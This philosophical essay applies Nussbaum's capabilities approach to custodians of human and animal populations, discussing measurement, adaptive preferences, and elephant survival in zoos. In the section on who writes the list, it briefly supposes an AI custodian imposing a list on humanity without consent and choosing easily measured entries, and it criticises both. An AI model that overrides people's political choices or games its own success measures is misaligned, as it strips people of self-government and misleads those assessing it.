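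Jeff McMahan, another moral individualist, raises a problem for this with an imaginary chimpanzee. A treatment in infancy gives the animal the mind of a ten-year-old child, but it later loses these powers and becomes an ordinary chimpanzee. The loss seems terrible, yet the animal is doing no worse than the norm for its species. If most chimpanzees received the treatment, the norm would presumably rise, and the untreated ones would count as badly off even though nothing in their own lives had changed.

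The second part of the example works best against a norm that is simply an average. Nussbaum's norm comes from evaluating a form of life, so it doesn't have to change whenever the average does. The first part is harder to answer, and the best response is probably to treat the species list as a minimum. An individual could then have further claims because of its own abilities and history. For example, an ape that grew up signing with humans could lose its main means of communication if its keepers moved it to a place where nobody signed. A custodian who knew this ape should count signing among its needs, even though signing wouldn't be on the species list.

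### Objections from disability theory

Many writers on disability object to a species norm because it seems to describe disabled people as defective members of their kind. Nussbaum invites this objection when she calls the disabled child's life tragic and "blighted and disharmonious", and says that science should prevent or cure such disabilities where possible. But many deaf people see themselves as members of a community with its own language rather than as people who need a cure. Disability theorists also argue that much of what holds disabled people back is in their surroundings, such as stairs and other people's prejudice.

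Nussbaum answers that the norm gives disabled people stronger claims. If a state could write a shorter list for a child with Down syndrome, it could give her very little and say that she had everything suitable for someone like her. This is why *Frontiers of Justice* insists on one list for all citizens. Nussbaum also argues that society owes such a child the re-education of public culture, so she doesn't locate the whole problem in the child's body. Her idea of combined capability likewise includes conditions outside the person.

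This is a good defence of giving everyone the same entitlements, but she can make it without calling anyone's life tragic. The list could include the ability to converse, learn and make friends without including the ability to hear. A deaf child can do all three by signing if enough people around her sign.

Writing the entries this broadly brings back some of the adaptability problem, since a custodian could claim that almost anything was an adequate substitute. The people concerned can at least argue about whether a substitute is good enough, but a tiger that ignores the ball on the rope can't explain what is missing.

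### The human baseline

Humans have lived in so many ways that it is hard to say which of them is the human form of life. For most of the species' history, people lived by foraging, which one might regard as our equivalent of the wild, though many children died young and nobody could read. Nussbaum's list requires an education that includes literacy and some mathematics and science, so she can't have derived it from the life of early foragers, and she doesn't claim to have derived it from any facts about human nature. Foraging life is still useful evidence, because needs that people had then and still have are probably not just products of modern society.

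Present-day life is a more natural starting point. The average life is a poor guide because very many people are already below Nussbaum's thresholds, so it would be better to look at the lives of people who are above all of them. Even then, some entries on the list depend on current institutions. For example, the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others might mean little if machines did nearly all paid work. People would then have to decide what the entry was meant to protect, which might be their income, their standing among others or their chance to do something useful.

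Suppose a benevolent custodian had taken over humanity in 1700 and guaranteed everyone the best life that educated people of the time could describe. Its list would probably have left out votes for women, and perhaps schooling for most girls. Even careful observation would not have corrected this, because women voted almost nowhere. The custodian could have met its own standard for three centuries while keeping women out of politics.

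People change their form of life by criticising it and trying something else, and a good list for humans has to leave them able to do this. Present-day knowledge can supply a minimum, but a custodian who treated today's list as final would repeat the mistake of 1700. A list for tigers needs to leave less room, if any, for this kind of change. People may need to correct it as they learn more, but tigers are unlikely to develop a new idea of how they should live.

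### Who may write the list

Nussbaum thinks humans can write principles of justice for animals that could never take part in writing them. Contract theories of justice assume that the people who choose the principles are also the ones the principles protect, but she sees no reason to assume this. She adds that writing principles for animals calls for restraint, since animals can't revise inadequate ones. She told McCordick that people should take animals' own signals very seriously when making laws. These signals can show that a list is wrong, but humans still have to interpret them and correct the list.

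Humans can agree on a list and change it. Nussbaum wrote hers alone, but she offers it as a proposal for public debate. She hopes it can gain what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same political principles for their own reasons. A Christian might support freedom of conscience because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because nobody should have to pretend to believe. To make this possible, the principles leave out disputed ideas such as the soul. Nussbaum accepts that agreement may take a long time.

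She also separates justifying a standard from imposing it. People may argue that a list of entitlements holds for every society, but this rarely gives them the right to enforce it on another country. When people "join together to give laws to themselves", she thinks others ought to respect this, even if the decision isn't fully justified. She makes exceptions for extreme cases and for states that don't meet minimal conditions of legitimacy.

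If a custodian, such as an AI system with power over humanity, adopted Nussbaum's ten capabilities word for word and enforced them without asking anyone, the way it adopted the list would violate the list, however good its contents were. The list includes being able to take an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life, and few choices govern people's lives more than the choice of which list to enforce.

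People would also lose a way to find mistakes in the list. Those who live under a list are often the first to notice what it leaves out, as women did with constitutions that men wrote. If they can only complain, the custodian decides whether a complaint reveals a flaw in the list or just a failure to adapt.

A custodian may have an interest in getting the list wrong. In *The Moral Status of Animals*, Nussbaum warns that the wish to protect a comfortable way of life that uses animals easily corrupts people's sympathy for them. She looks to theories of justice to prevent this, but they offer weak protection if the custodian also chooses the theory. An AI system might have no comforts to protect, but it could still favour entries that are easy to satisfy or measure, for example by defining play as hours of entertainment.

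People have often excluded one another, so someone might reply that a well-informed custodian would write a better list than they would. Nussbaum takes that history seriously. She criticises Rawls for being willing to accept hierarchical societies as members in good standing of the international community, because this lets a dominant group decide what everyone else is entitled to, even when those people cannot leave. So it isn't enough for humans to write the list. Each person needs a say in it, including those whom local leaders would prefer to ignore.

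A custodian could help by supplying evidence, drafting proposals and pointing out who had been left out, but the people who will live under the list should decide whether to adopt or amend it. Their agreement would also have to be genuine, which is difficult to ensure when the custodian controls their food and their children's schooling. At the very least, they would need to be able to reject the custodian's draft without losing either.

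## Setting the pass marks and gathering the evidence

A custodian with a list of capabilities knows what to look at, but someone still has to decide how much of each capability is enough and what evidence would show that a creature has that much.

Nussbaum requires a demanding minimum on all ten items, and governments can't always bring everyone up to it. In *Creating Capabilities*, she discusses poor parents who need their children's labour to survive and so keep them out of school. Whatever such parents choose, the child loses something that justice requires. Nussbaum wants governments to look for ways to remove the conflict, as the Indian state of Kerala did by introducing flexible school hours and free midday meals.

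The rule against making up for one capability with another allows hard choices about money, but a custodian who builds clinics instead of schools still has to record the lack of schooling as a failure. One reason is that capabilities have no common unit. Nobody can work out how many concerts would make up for not allowing a woman to leave her village, and she might reasonably refuse any number.

Nussbaum leaves the exact levels to each country's own political process, within limits. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, point out that it is not clear where they lie. Nussbaum holds that for some items only an equal share is enough. Half a vote would not be adequate for women, but people can be adequately housed in houses of different sizes. By this reasoning, the pass mark for political control and social standing is equality, while the pass mark for free movement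 and play is a sufficient amount. For animals, the sufficient amount has to come from evidence about the species. An independent assessor should set it before seeing any results, because a custodian could easily set it just below the level its animals already reach.

### Counting shortfalls with the Alkire–Foster method

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed a widely used method for counting people who fall below several thresholds at once. It is the basis of the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes with a research centre at Oxford.

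The index has ten indicators across three dimensions, which are health, education and standard of living. Each dimension counts for a third of the index, and its indicators share that weight equally (Our World in Data). Nutrition is one of two health indicators, so it counts for a sixth. Electricity is one of six indicators of living standards, so it counts for an eighteenth.

There are two cutoffs. The first is a minimum for each indicator, such as six years of schooling for at least one member of the household. The second applies to the person, who counts as poor if she falls short on indicators that make up at least a third of the total weight. Someone who is undernourished and has neither electricity nor clean water falls short on 5/18 of the weight, or about 28%, so she doesn't count as poor.

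Researchers then calculate the headcount ratio H, which is the share of the population who are poor, and the intensity A, which is the average share of the weighted indicators on which poor people fall short. The index is H × A, which economists call the adjusted headcount ratio. In Vanuatu, according to UNDP's *Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2025), 27.8% of people were poor and the intensity was 42.1%, so the index was 0.278 × 0.421 = 0.117. Researchers multiply by intensity so that the index rises when someone who is already poor falls short on another indicator, which leaves H unchanged.

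UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) summarises the newest edition, which puts the number of poor people at 1.2 billion across 108 countries with 78% of the world's population. On a like-for-like basis, the number is 51.5 million higher than in the previous edition, the first increase since the index began. But not all of this increase means that people's lives got worse. In 95 countries with no new survey, updated population estimates alone added 15.8 million, and some of the remaining change comes from differences in which indicators the surveys covered. In Angola and Zambia, the share of people in poverty fell, but the number rose because the population grew.

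The index can't show how well a population has been preserved, because it has no indicators for free movement, friendship, play or a say in politics, but its method works with any list of indicators.

### One population under three rules

Imagine ten people in a custodian's care. An assessor scores each person from 0 to 10 on the five capabilities that a preserved population is most likely to lose, and the pass mark is 6 for every capability. Six of the people, B to G, have identical scores.

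| Person | Bodily integrity | Affiliation | Play | Practical reason | Control over environment | Items below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B to G (each) | 9 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 9 | 8 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| I | 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| J | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The average of all fifty scores is 7.0, so the custodian would pass a test that required only an average of 6, even though nine of the ten people have too little control over their environment.

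Under the Alkire–Foster method, with five equally weighted items and a second cutoff of one third, a person counts as deprived if they fall short on at least two items. H, I and J do, so the headcount is 30%. They fall short on 40%, 60% and 80% of the items, an average of 60%, so the adjusted headcount is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. An inspector would learn that three people are in serious trouble, but the calculation leaves out B to G, because each falls short on only one item.

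If everyone has to meet every threshold, only A passes, and the custodian is treating nine people unjustly. This verdict follows from Nussbaum's theory, but on its own it leaves out how much worse off J is than B.

An assessor can get the same strictness and more information by keeping the Alkire–Foster formula and lowering the second cutoff to a single shortfall. The headcount is then 90%, the intensity is 33%, and the adjusted headcount is 0.30, or 15 shortfalls out of a possible 50. Nine of the 15 are in control over the environment. When nearly everyone lacks the same thing, the custodian's management is a more likely cause than individual bad luck.

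The higher cutoff makes sense for a poverty index, which is meant to identify people with several hardships at once. A single shortfall in a household survey might also be an error or a choice. But the higher cutoff leaves out many people with real shortfalls. In Vanuatu, UNDP classed 27.8% of people as poor and another 26.5% as vulnerable, meaning they fell short on between a fifth and a third of the weighted indicators. A custodian would have a strong incentive to prefer a cutoff that left such people out.

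Counting shortfalls has a weakness too, because it ignores their size. B's score of 3 for control counts the same as J's score of 1, though J is further below the line. But the assessor only has to know which side of the line each person is on. An average requires much more, because it assumes that one point of play is worth exactly one point of control.

A death can also improve the result under all three rules. If J dies and the assessor removes her from the table, the average rises from 7.0 to about 7.4 and the adjusted headcount under the higher cutoff falls from 0.18 to 0.11. The assessor should therefore keep counting everyone who was alive at the start, and record any early death as a failure on the first item of Nussbaum's list.

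### Passing a threshold and being no worse off than before

Suppose a custodian takes over the care of a woman and raises her score for control from 2 to 4. She is better off but still below the threshold. If a man's score falls from 10 to 7 in the same period, he is still above the threshold but has lost a good deal. A record of only who passes would show her as a failure and him as a success.

The difference would matter greatly if a custodian took over the care of humanity today, because it would fail the threshold test on its first day without having harmed anyone. By UNDP's measure, 1.2 billion people are already poor, and since that measure leaves out most of Nussbaum's list, the number below at least one of her thresholds is surely larger. Alkire and Selden (2026), in *Multidimensional Poverty in Least Developed Countries*, report that half of the poor people in the measure's 2025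 edition lived in the least developed countries, which had less than a fifth of the population it covered.

Requiring only that nobody end up worse off is much too weak, though, because a custodian could leave all 1.2 billion people exactly as they were for a century and pass. It seems better to require the custodian to meet the thresholds as fast as its means allow and, separately, not to make anyone worse off along the way. A very powerful custodian should be expected to meet them quickly.

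Losses above the threshold are harder to judge, because Nussbaum deliberately leaves open what justice requires there. They should still appear in the record, because a custodian who took everyone from 10 to 6 over several decades would have removed much of people's freedom without ever failing the test.

A custodian that can't repair everything at once also has to decide what to repair first. Wolff and de-Shalit recommend starting with what they call fertile functionings, which tend to improve other parts of a life. Nussbaum thinks access to credit worked this way for Vasanti, the woman in Gujarat, because it let her earn an income.

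### Turning the list into questions

For humans, an assessor can start working out the scores in the table by asking people questions. In *The Development of Capability Indicators* (2009), the economist Paul Anand and colleagues turned Nussbaum's list into a questionnaire with more than 60 questions and surveyed about 1,000 adults in Britain. Some questions concern opportunities directly, such as whether people feel free to express their political views. Others concern obstacles, such as how safe people feel walking alone near their homes. Anand and other researchers later cut the questionnaire to 18 questions for judging public health projects.

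Anand and colleagues found that answers from many parts of the list were associated with life satisfaction. This is some evidence that the questions cover things people care about. But it can't show that the questions measure capability correctly if satisfaction is an unreliable guide to how well people are living. People can also misjudge how safe they are, so an assessor should compare their answers with records of assaults.

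Researchers have also applied the list to technology. In *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI*, Williams and Wen (2021) searched the 17 research papers from a 2020 meeting on AI and human-robot interaction for any sign that a paper's authors wanted to advance one of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. They found it in five papers. Four of these dealt with avoiding pain, which belongs to the item on senses, imagination and thought. Four dealt with affiliation, three with bodily health, two with life and one with play. Williams and Wen placed none under practical reason or control over one's environment. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that they made the judgements themselves, though they tried to be generous.

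Engineers perhaps naturally think of health and pain before political control, and a custodian's designers might do the same. Eleven of the other twelve papers had abstract aims, such as making robots explainable or trustworthy, without saying whom this would help. Williams and Wen note that trust can be dangerous if people use it to make others comply with those in power.

Ratti and Graves propose a more detailed procedure for auditing medical AI. The developers write down how they built a system, and software flags the places where they relied on assumptions about the system's users. Ethicists or social scientists study these places and then meet the developers to discuss changes. One example is a programme that delivers meals to patients with diabetes. If its designers assume that everyone has a freezer and a microwave, the meals may be of little use to a homeless patient. The same patient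 might be missing from the data if the designers used only complete medical records.

This is a good way to find people who get nothing from a benefit that formally exists. But Ratti and Graves set no pass mark, and they limit their example to health. Williams and Wen also leave open who should decide what level of a capability is enough. Both checklists help people notice what they have overlooked, but neither could show that a custodian had failed.

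### When contentment is poor evidence

J, who is below the threshold on four out of five items, might tell the assessor that she is perfectly happy. This could mean that the scores are wrong, or that she no longer wants what she can't have.

In *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster (1983) called the second possibility an adaptive preference and illustrated it with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox doesn't choose to stop wanting them, and he doesn't notice that he changed his mind because they were out of reach. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. An outsider may find it hard to tell the two apart, because both people will say they are content.

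Amartya Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows in Bengal were an especially deprived group, so they were very unlikely to be that much healthier. They had probably come to regard poor health as normal, or didn't think their complaints mattered. A custodian that relied on answers like these would spend its money on the widowers.

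Nussbaum gives the example of women who grow up believing that a good woman doesn't go to university or take part in politics. They may feel no pain at being left out until a political movement shows them what they are missing. She thinks much the same is true of animals. An animal deprived of a little of what it needs may notice and suffer, while one deprived of nearly everything from birth may not miss any of it. A custodian who deprives an animal more could therefore score better on a measure of suffering.

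A captive-born animal can be frustrated without knowing what would relieve it, even though it probably can't long for a habitat it has never known. Hens in bare cages often pace before they lay an egg, even if they have never had a nest. So the behaviour of captive-born animals may show some of what they lack. This evidence misses needs that don't show in behaviour, and the needs of animals that have stopped trying to meet them.

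### Learned helplessness

The psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, described an experiment on 24 dogs in three groups of eight. They strapped the first group into harnesses and gave each dog 64 electric shocks, which it could stop by pressing a panel with its head. The second group got the same amount of shock but could not stop it. The third group got no shocks at this stage.

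A day later, the experimenters put each dog in a box where it could escape a shock by jumping over a barrier into the other half. Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of their ten trials. None of the dogs that had been able to stop them did this badly, and only one of the dogs with no earlier shocks did. Since the first two groups had received the same amount of shock, the difference must have come from whether they could control it.

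Brain research since the dog experiments, mostly in rats, suggests that passivity is an unlearned response to long-lasting bad events, and that animals learn that they have control. When a rat finds that it can stop a shock, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits the brainstem region that makes it passive. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Seligman and Maier therefore reversed their original conclusion that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference.

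This is worrying for preservation, because bad conditions that a population has never been able to influence might be enough to leave it helpless, even if its custodian never taught it to be. The experiments also show why staying behind an open gate is not sufficient evidence of wanting to stay. In a follow-up study, Seligman, Maier and James Geer had to drag helpless dogs across the barrier repeatedly before the dogs began to escape on their own.

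But the experiments used severe electric shocks, whereas most custodians who keep a population idle also keep it comfortable. A well-fed animal that ignores an open gate may be afraid of what is outside, or may like where it is. The experiments give an assessor a reason to investigate, but they don't show which explanation is right.

### The reply that only felt welfare matters

Some philosophers would object to counting J's shortfalls against the custodian. If she really feels happy and will continue to, they think nothing in her life needs fixing. They would say the same of a captive-born tiger that enjoys its life. Someone who feels sorry for it may only be imagining how they would feel in its place.

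Nussbaum's main answer is Nozick's experience machine. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, which seems to show that they care about more than how their lives feel. But they might refuse partly because they prefer the life they know. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the example in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, asking students to imagine they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay.

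De Brigard's result weakens the experience machine argument, because a preference for the familiar seems to explain much of people's answers. It doesn't show that only feelings matter, since about half of the students wanted to leave a familiar life for an unknown reality. It also gives no evidence about tigers. An animal probably has no opinion about whether its experiences are real, so the view that only felt welfare matters is more plausible for many animals than for humans.

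L. W. Sumner (1996), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, defends a version of the view that takes adaptive preferences seriously. He holds that people's welfare depends on how satisfied they are with their lives, but that their satisfaction counts fully only if they are informed and have made up their own minds. On this view, J's happiness might not count for much if the custodian had brought her up to believe that nobody lives any better.

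In practice, the two sides need much of the same evidence. An animal that lies still all day may be at peace, bored or depressed, and even someone who cares only about feelings has to find out which. Their real disagreement is about a creature that is contented, will stay contented and could never find out about the alternatives. Nussbaum would say that it may still lack something it is owed. This seems right for a human population, because otherwise a custodian could improve its record by hiding information, but it is much less certain for an animal that shows no sign of frustration.

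### The danger of overruling contented people

A custodian could also misuse the idea of adaptive preferences. If people say they like their way of life, the custodian could reply that they only think so because they have known nothing else, and then change whatever it wants.

The philosopher Serene Khader (2011) warns against this in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. She points out that deprived people often know what they are missing and are making the best of bad options. A woman who gives most of the food to her husband and sons may do so because she has no income of her own and needs their goodwill, not because she believes she deserves less. Trying to correct her values would insult her and leave her just as hungry, whereas a wage might immediately change what she does.

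Khader therefore uses a narrow definition. A preference is adaptive in the troubling sense only if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up under better conditions and after thinking it over. The last condition is especially useful because people can check it. Someone who calls J's contentment adaptive is predicting that J would want a different life if she had more choice. If she gets that choice and still wants the same life, the prediction was wrong.

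Khader recommends discussing such preferences with the people who hold them, rather than using force. This fits the distinction between a capability and a functioning. A custodian who thinks that J ought to take part in politics should make sure that she can, and then accept it if she stays at home.

It also matters who is arguing that a population has adaptive preferences, meaning that its wishes have shrunk to fit its circumstances. An outside inspector who doubts a population's contentment for this reason should look more closely at the custodian, whereas a custodian who doubts it may be looking for permission to interfere. Complaints should be treated differently from contentment. People with adaptive preferences tend to complain too little, so a custodian can't use the argument to dismiss a complaint.

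### Comparison, trial and exit

An assessor who can't rely on contentment can start by comparing the population with similar creatures that live under different conditions. Seligman and Maier could separate the effect of control from the effect of pain only because they compared groups that received the same shocks but had different amounts of control. A custodian could make a similar comparison without hurting anyone. It could let half of its villages, chosen by lot, run their own schools for five years, then check whether people there plan further ahead or take on more for themselves than people in the other villages.

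Without a lottery, comparisons can easily mislead. If the people who leave a settlement do better than those who stay, this may be because the young and healthy are more likely to leave. A custodian in charge of every member of a population also has nobody outside its control to compare them with. It would have to rely on records from before it took over, or let some groups run their own affairs.

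The population can also try the alternatives. In the 1970s, the animal welfare scientist Marian Dawkins gave hens a choice between a cage and an outdoor run. Hens that had been living in cages tended to choose the cage at first, but came to prefer the run after trying it a few times. If Dawkins had recorded only their first choice, she might have concluded that they preferred cages.

Some experiments also measure how hard an animal will work for what it chooses. Georgia Mason and colleagues (2001), in *Frustrations of Fur-Farmed Mink*, let 16 captive mink push through weighted doors to reach extras such as toys, a second nest and a pool of water. The mink worked hardest for the pool. When the experimenters shut them out of it, their levels of a stress hormone rose about as much as when they had no food. This shows that a pool would have been very valuable to mink that have never seen water,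 which is more useful for a custodian to know than whether such mink suffer from the lack of it. The experiment doesn't show that they suffer, because the mink it tested had already swum in the pool.

A trial has to be long enough for the novelty to wear off. The order of the conditions also matters, because people and animals often favour what they already know. To account for this, an assessor can start half the group with the old conditions and half with the new, then swap them. Those who have never had control may first need practice with simple decisions that visibly change something, or they may not explore the alternative at all.

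For people, it is particularly useful to see what they do when they can leave, but the option has to be real. A woman who may legally leave, but would lose her house and her children if she did, hasn't shown by staying that she is content. She would also need to know what life outside is like, have enough money to get started there, and be able to come back if it went badly. If only 3 people in 100 leave a settlement where leaving means destitution, that is almost no evidence that the others want to be there. The same figure is fairly good evidence that most of the others want to stay if the custodian pays for the move and holds leavers' homes for two years.

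Even then, some may stay only because their friends and parents do. An assessor could ask them separately whether they would go if the others came too, and let groups leave together. Young children can't decide for themselves, so a family's choice to stay is weak evidence about how the settlement suits its children. The children should get the same offer again as adults.

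## Testing the list on zoos

Zoos are a good first test of the list because many of the species they keep also live outside them, so an assessor can compare the two groups. Zoos also hold decades of records on births, deaths and transfers. Few custodians have more control than a zoo, which decides what its animals eat, where they sleep and whether they breed.

### Which animals Nussbaum would keep out of zoos

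Nussbaum judges zoos by how much of its typical behaviour each species can keep up in one, and she doesn't want to abolish them all. In Clearer Thinking's *The capabilities approach to welfare* (2023), a podcast interview, she calls zoos unethical for elephants, large marine mammals such as dolphins and whales, and most large predators. An elephant needs a vast space and a large group of other elephants, but she thinks zoos often assume that it can be happy in a small enclosure because a human can be happy in a small apartment.

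Nussbaum treats apes as a mixed case. The primatologist Frans de Waal did much of his research on a chimpanzee colony at Arnhem in the Netherlands, which has a large island to itself. The chimpanzees can't leave the island, but Nussbaum thinks they can still live as chimpanzees do. Fish can probably live well enough in a large and varied enclosure, and so can some smaller animals if they have enough company of their own kind. She says parrots need little company and can do well even in a laboratory, as Alex did with the scientist Irene Pepperberg.

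Some of these judgements are questionable. Alex was an African grey, and wild African greys often roost in flocks of hundreds, so Nussbaum seems wrong about what his species needs. Arnhem is also a weaker example than she suggests. In 1980, two of the colony's males fatally injured a third, Luit, in their night quarters. Wild chimpanzees also kill one another, but a wild male has a better chance of escaping. An assessor who scores affiliation should therefore check both how many companions an animal has and whether it can avoid them.

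Her verdict on large predators is consistent with her praise for the tiger's ball on a rope, because a tiger with a ball to pounce on still has no territory to patrol.

### How a reserve differs from a zoo

After the New York Review of Books published "A Peopled Wilderness", an essay taken from Nussbaum's book, the biologist Adam Wilkins wrote to the magazine that most vertebrates need large areas of basically untouched habitat. In her reply, Nussbaum repeats that humans already control every habitat. Some biologists want to leave 30 to 50% of the planet free of human interference, but she points out that this would take a massive human project, including large-scale control of human fertility. In her view, humans are custodians of wildlife reserves just as they are of zoos.

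The staff of a reserve mostly manage dangers to the animals, though, whereas zookeepers manage nearly everything the animals do. In Overthink's *Martha Nussbaum on Animal Justice*, another podcast interview, Nussbaum describes a large refuge in Kenya whose staff keep out poachers, limit the number of visitors, spray against tsetse flies and treat some diseases, but otherwise interfere little with how the animals live. She also supports scientists who operate on injured elephants and tigers in the wild and help to rear orphans, because they usually do it to return the animal to its own group.

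A place doesn't pass the test just because it is called a reserve. On a safari in Botswana, Nussbaum found that the operators were keeping up the numbers of an endangered species of wild dog so that tourists could watch the dogs tear antelopes apart. She calls this "sado-tourism" and wants it to stop. The dogs may have been surviving very well, but she thinks the operators were using both the dogs and the antelopes for a show.

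A sanctuary is somewhere between a zoo and a reserve. It typically gives former zoo or circus animals more space than a zoo and doesn't breed them or put them on show, but it still fences them in and feeds them. It should do better than most zoos on movement and perhaps on company. It is likely to differ little on control over the environment, because the staff still make most of the decisions.

### How long zoo elephants live

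Elephants are the hardest case for a zoo, and researchers have studied them long enough for a detailed audit. The first item on the list is a life of normal length. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) covers 786 female elephants that lived in European zoos between 1960 and 2005. It compares the African elephants with 1,089 in Amboseli National Park in Kenya, and the Asian elephants with 2,905 that worked for the state logging company in Burma.

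The median lifespan of female African elephants born in zoos was 16.9 years, excluding premature births and stillbirths. In Amboseli it was 56.0 years excluding deaths caused by people, and 35.9 including them. Asian females born in captivity had a median of 18.9 years in zoos and 41.7 in the logging camps. The African zoo median is uncertain. The data gave no upper limit for it, presumably because many of the elephants were young and still alive. But by 2005, the last year of the data, an adult African female in a zoo was still about 2.8 times as likely to die as one in Amboseli was to die of natural causes, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 6.5.

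Some results suggest where the harm comes from. In zoos, an Asian elephant's first pregnancy had a 42% chance of producing a calf that lived to the age of one, compared with 83% in the logging camps. Asian elephants born in zoos also died earlier as adults than those caught in the wild, which typically arrived at zoos when they were about three and a half. Clubb and colleagues infer from this that the damage happens before birth or in early infancy. Moving an Asian elephant to another zoo raised its risk of death for four years. Calves that zoos took from their mothers at a young age also tended to die sooner, though the evidence for this was weaker. So a loss of affiliation may affect the figures for life years after a zoo has separated the animals.

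Zoos have improved since then. *The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* (2022) reported that adults of both species were surviving better than in the past, within the range of some free-ranging populations. The Zoological Society of London (ZSL), which runs London Zoo, led a larger study of more than 3,000 elephants, comparing the years 1960 to 1992 with 1992 to 2024. According to ZSL (2026), life expectancy rose by up to 21% for females and 44% for males. In the later period, survival in zoos was comparable to, and sometimes higher than, survival in Kenya's Amboseli and Samburu populations and among Burma's timber elephants.

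Lewis, in *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, disputes what this shows. He works for Born Free, a charity that wants Britain to phase out elephants in zoos. He notes that the African comparison includes deaths caused by people, and that Samburu's elephants have survived less well than comparable populations. Infant survival in zoos was still lower than in the comparison groups for African females and for Asian elephants of both sexes.

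The objection about human-caused deaths is good if zoos are judged against what a healthy elephant can manage, because a zoo shouldn't get credit when poachers kill elephants somewhere else. But those deaths matter if the zoo is deciding whether to send a particular elephant to a place with poachers. Lewis is less fair when he compares average life expectancies in zoos (30 to 40 years) with the greatest ages that wild elephants reach, since few wild elephants live that long.

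*The historical development of zoo elephant survivorship* recommends judging zoos by their improvement over time rather than against figures from free-ranging elephants. Tracking improvement would help show whether a zoo's reforms are working, but a zoo that started with terrible survival could improve every decade and still be below the threshold.

On balance, the gap in adult survival has narrowed a great deal and may have closed in comparison with some populations. Zoos still seem to fall short on calf survival.

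### Movement, company, play and choice

Martindale's *Toward a Real-Life Zootopia* reports that wild elephants typically roam over at least 1,500 square kilometres, while the American zoo association requires 500 square metres. That minimum is about the size of two tennis courts, and the wild range is three million times larger. Many zoos provide more than the minimum, but none could come close to the wild range.

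The ratio exaggerates what an elephant needs, because wild elephants walk partly to find food and water, and a zoo supplies both. African savannah elephants released from captivity have moved much like wild ones. This suggests that captivity need not destroy the ability to range widely, but they too had to find their own food. A better test would give well-fed elephants much more land and measure how far they went after the novelty wore off. Until zoos can show that their elephants would stay close by, it seems reasonable to fail most zoos on free movement.

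Company is easier to assess. Lewis cites a 2021 report by Britain's Elephant Welfare Group, which found that adult females in British zoos lived in groups of 2.7 on average, while wild groups had between 6 and 60. The New Yorker's *The Elephant in the Courtroom* (2022) describes Happy, an Asian elephant at the Bronx Zoo, who didn't get along with Patty, the only other elephant there. The zoo kept them on opposite sides of a cable fence. In a large herd, each could have avoided the other and still had company.

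Nobody seems to have collected data on play in zoo elephants that would allow a similar comparison. Zoos have tried to encourage play with pools, mud and objects to explore, and a young elephant living with others its own age could probably reach the threshold in a good zoo. An adult living alone has far fewer opportunities to play, even if her keepers give her many toys.

About a third of British zoo elephants perform stereotypies, repetitive movements such as swaying that have no obvious purpose. Martindale puts the figure for captive elephants at almost two-thirds. Stereotypies are evidence that something is or was wrong, but they don't show which capability is missing. An animal can also continue them long after its conditions improve, so a reformed zoo might look worse than it is.

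An assessor can start judging practical reason by looking at small choices. The same British report found that half of zoos didn't let their elephants move freely between indoors and outdoors year-round. A zoo could correct this by redesigning a building and leaving a door open. Breeding raises a more serious problem. According to *‘Mortality crisis’: one in four elephant calves born in US zoos die*, an article by the campaign group Species Unite, breeding centres artificially inseminate females from as young as eight, while wild elephants generally have their first calf in their early teens. The practice overrides the female's choice of mate and also violates her bodily integrity.

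The table separates what a well-funded zoo could put right from what would remain.

| Capability | What better keeping can repair | What captivity still blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | Many calf deaths, obesity and diseased feet | Probably nothing, in principle |
| Bodily integrity | Rough handling and forced breeding | Walking as far as the elephant wants |
| Affiliation | Isolation, and the separation of calves from their mothers | Leaving for another herd, or coming and going as grown males do |
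| Play | Bare ground and a lack of playmates | Little, if the group is large enough |
| Practical reason | Locked doors and fixed routines | Choosing where to travel and when to move on |
| Control over one's environment | Some choice of food, shade and resting place | Keeping a home and companions against the zoo's wishes |

Several entries in the last column depend on size. If a zoo acquired a few hundred square kilometres and let several herds mix there, its elephants could travel and change companions, and the zoo would be more like a reserve. The last row does not depend on size, because the zoo could still remove an elephant from the land whenever it liked.

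### Whether captivity itself needs a defence

In *Against Zoos*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson argues that there is a moral presumption against keeping wild animals in captivity. If people have duties to animals, these surely include respecting animals' most important interests when nothing more urgent conflicts, and most animals have a strong interest in not being taken from the wild and confined. If people have duties concerning animals but not to them, as Kant thought, they should still think badly of someone who confines animals for no good reason. Either way, a zoo needs to show that captivity brings important benefits that nobody could get without it.

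Jamieson considers four such benefits and finds all of them too weak to justify most zoos. He thinks amusement is obviously not enough. On education, he cites a 1979 survey in which zoo visitors knew only slightly more about animals than people with no interest in them. He suggests that zoos might teach more with empty cages and signs explaining why they were empty. Few zoos did serious research, and much of it was aimed at improving zoos. He takes the fourth benefit, preserving species, more seriously.

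Much of his evidence is now very old. His argument also starts with animals taken from the wild, whereas many zoo animals were born in captivity and have never lost a habitat. Nussbaum can extend the presumption to them, because she counts a capability as missing even if the animal has never had it and doesn't feel the loss. This gives the zoo the burden of proof without condemning it in advance. If a fish in a large tank can do nearly everything that matters to its kind, the zoo has met that burden.

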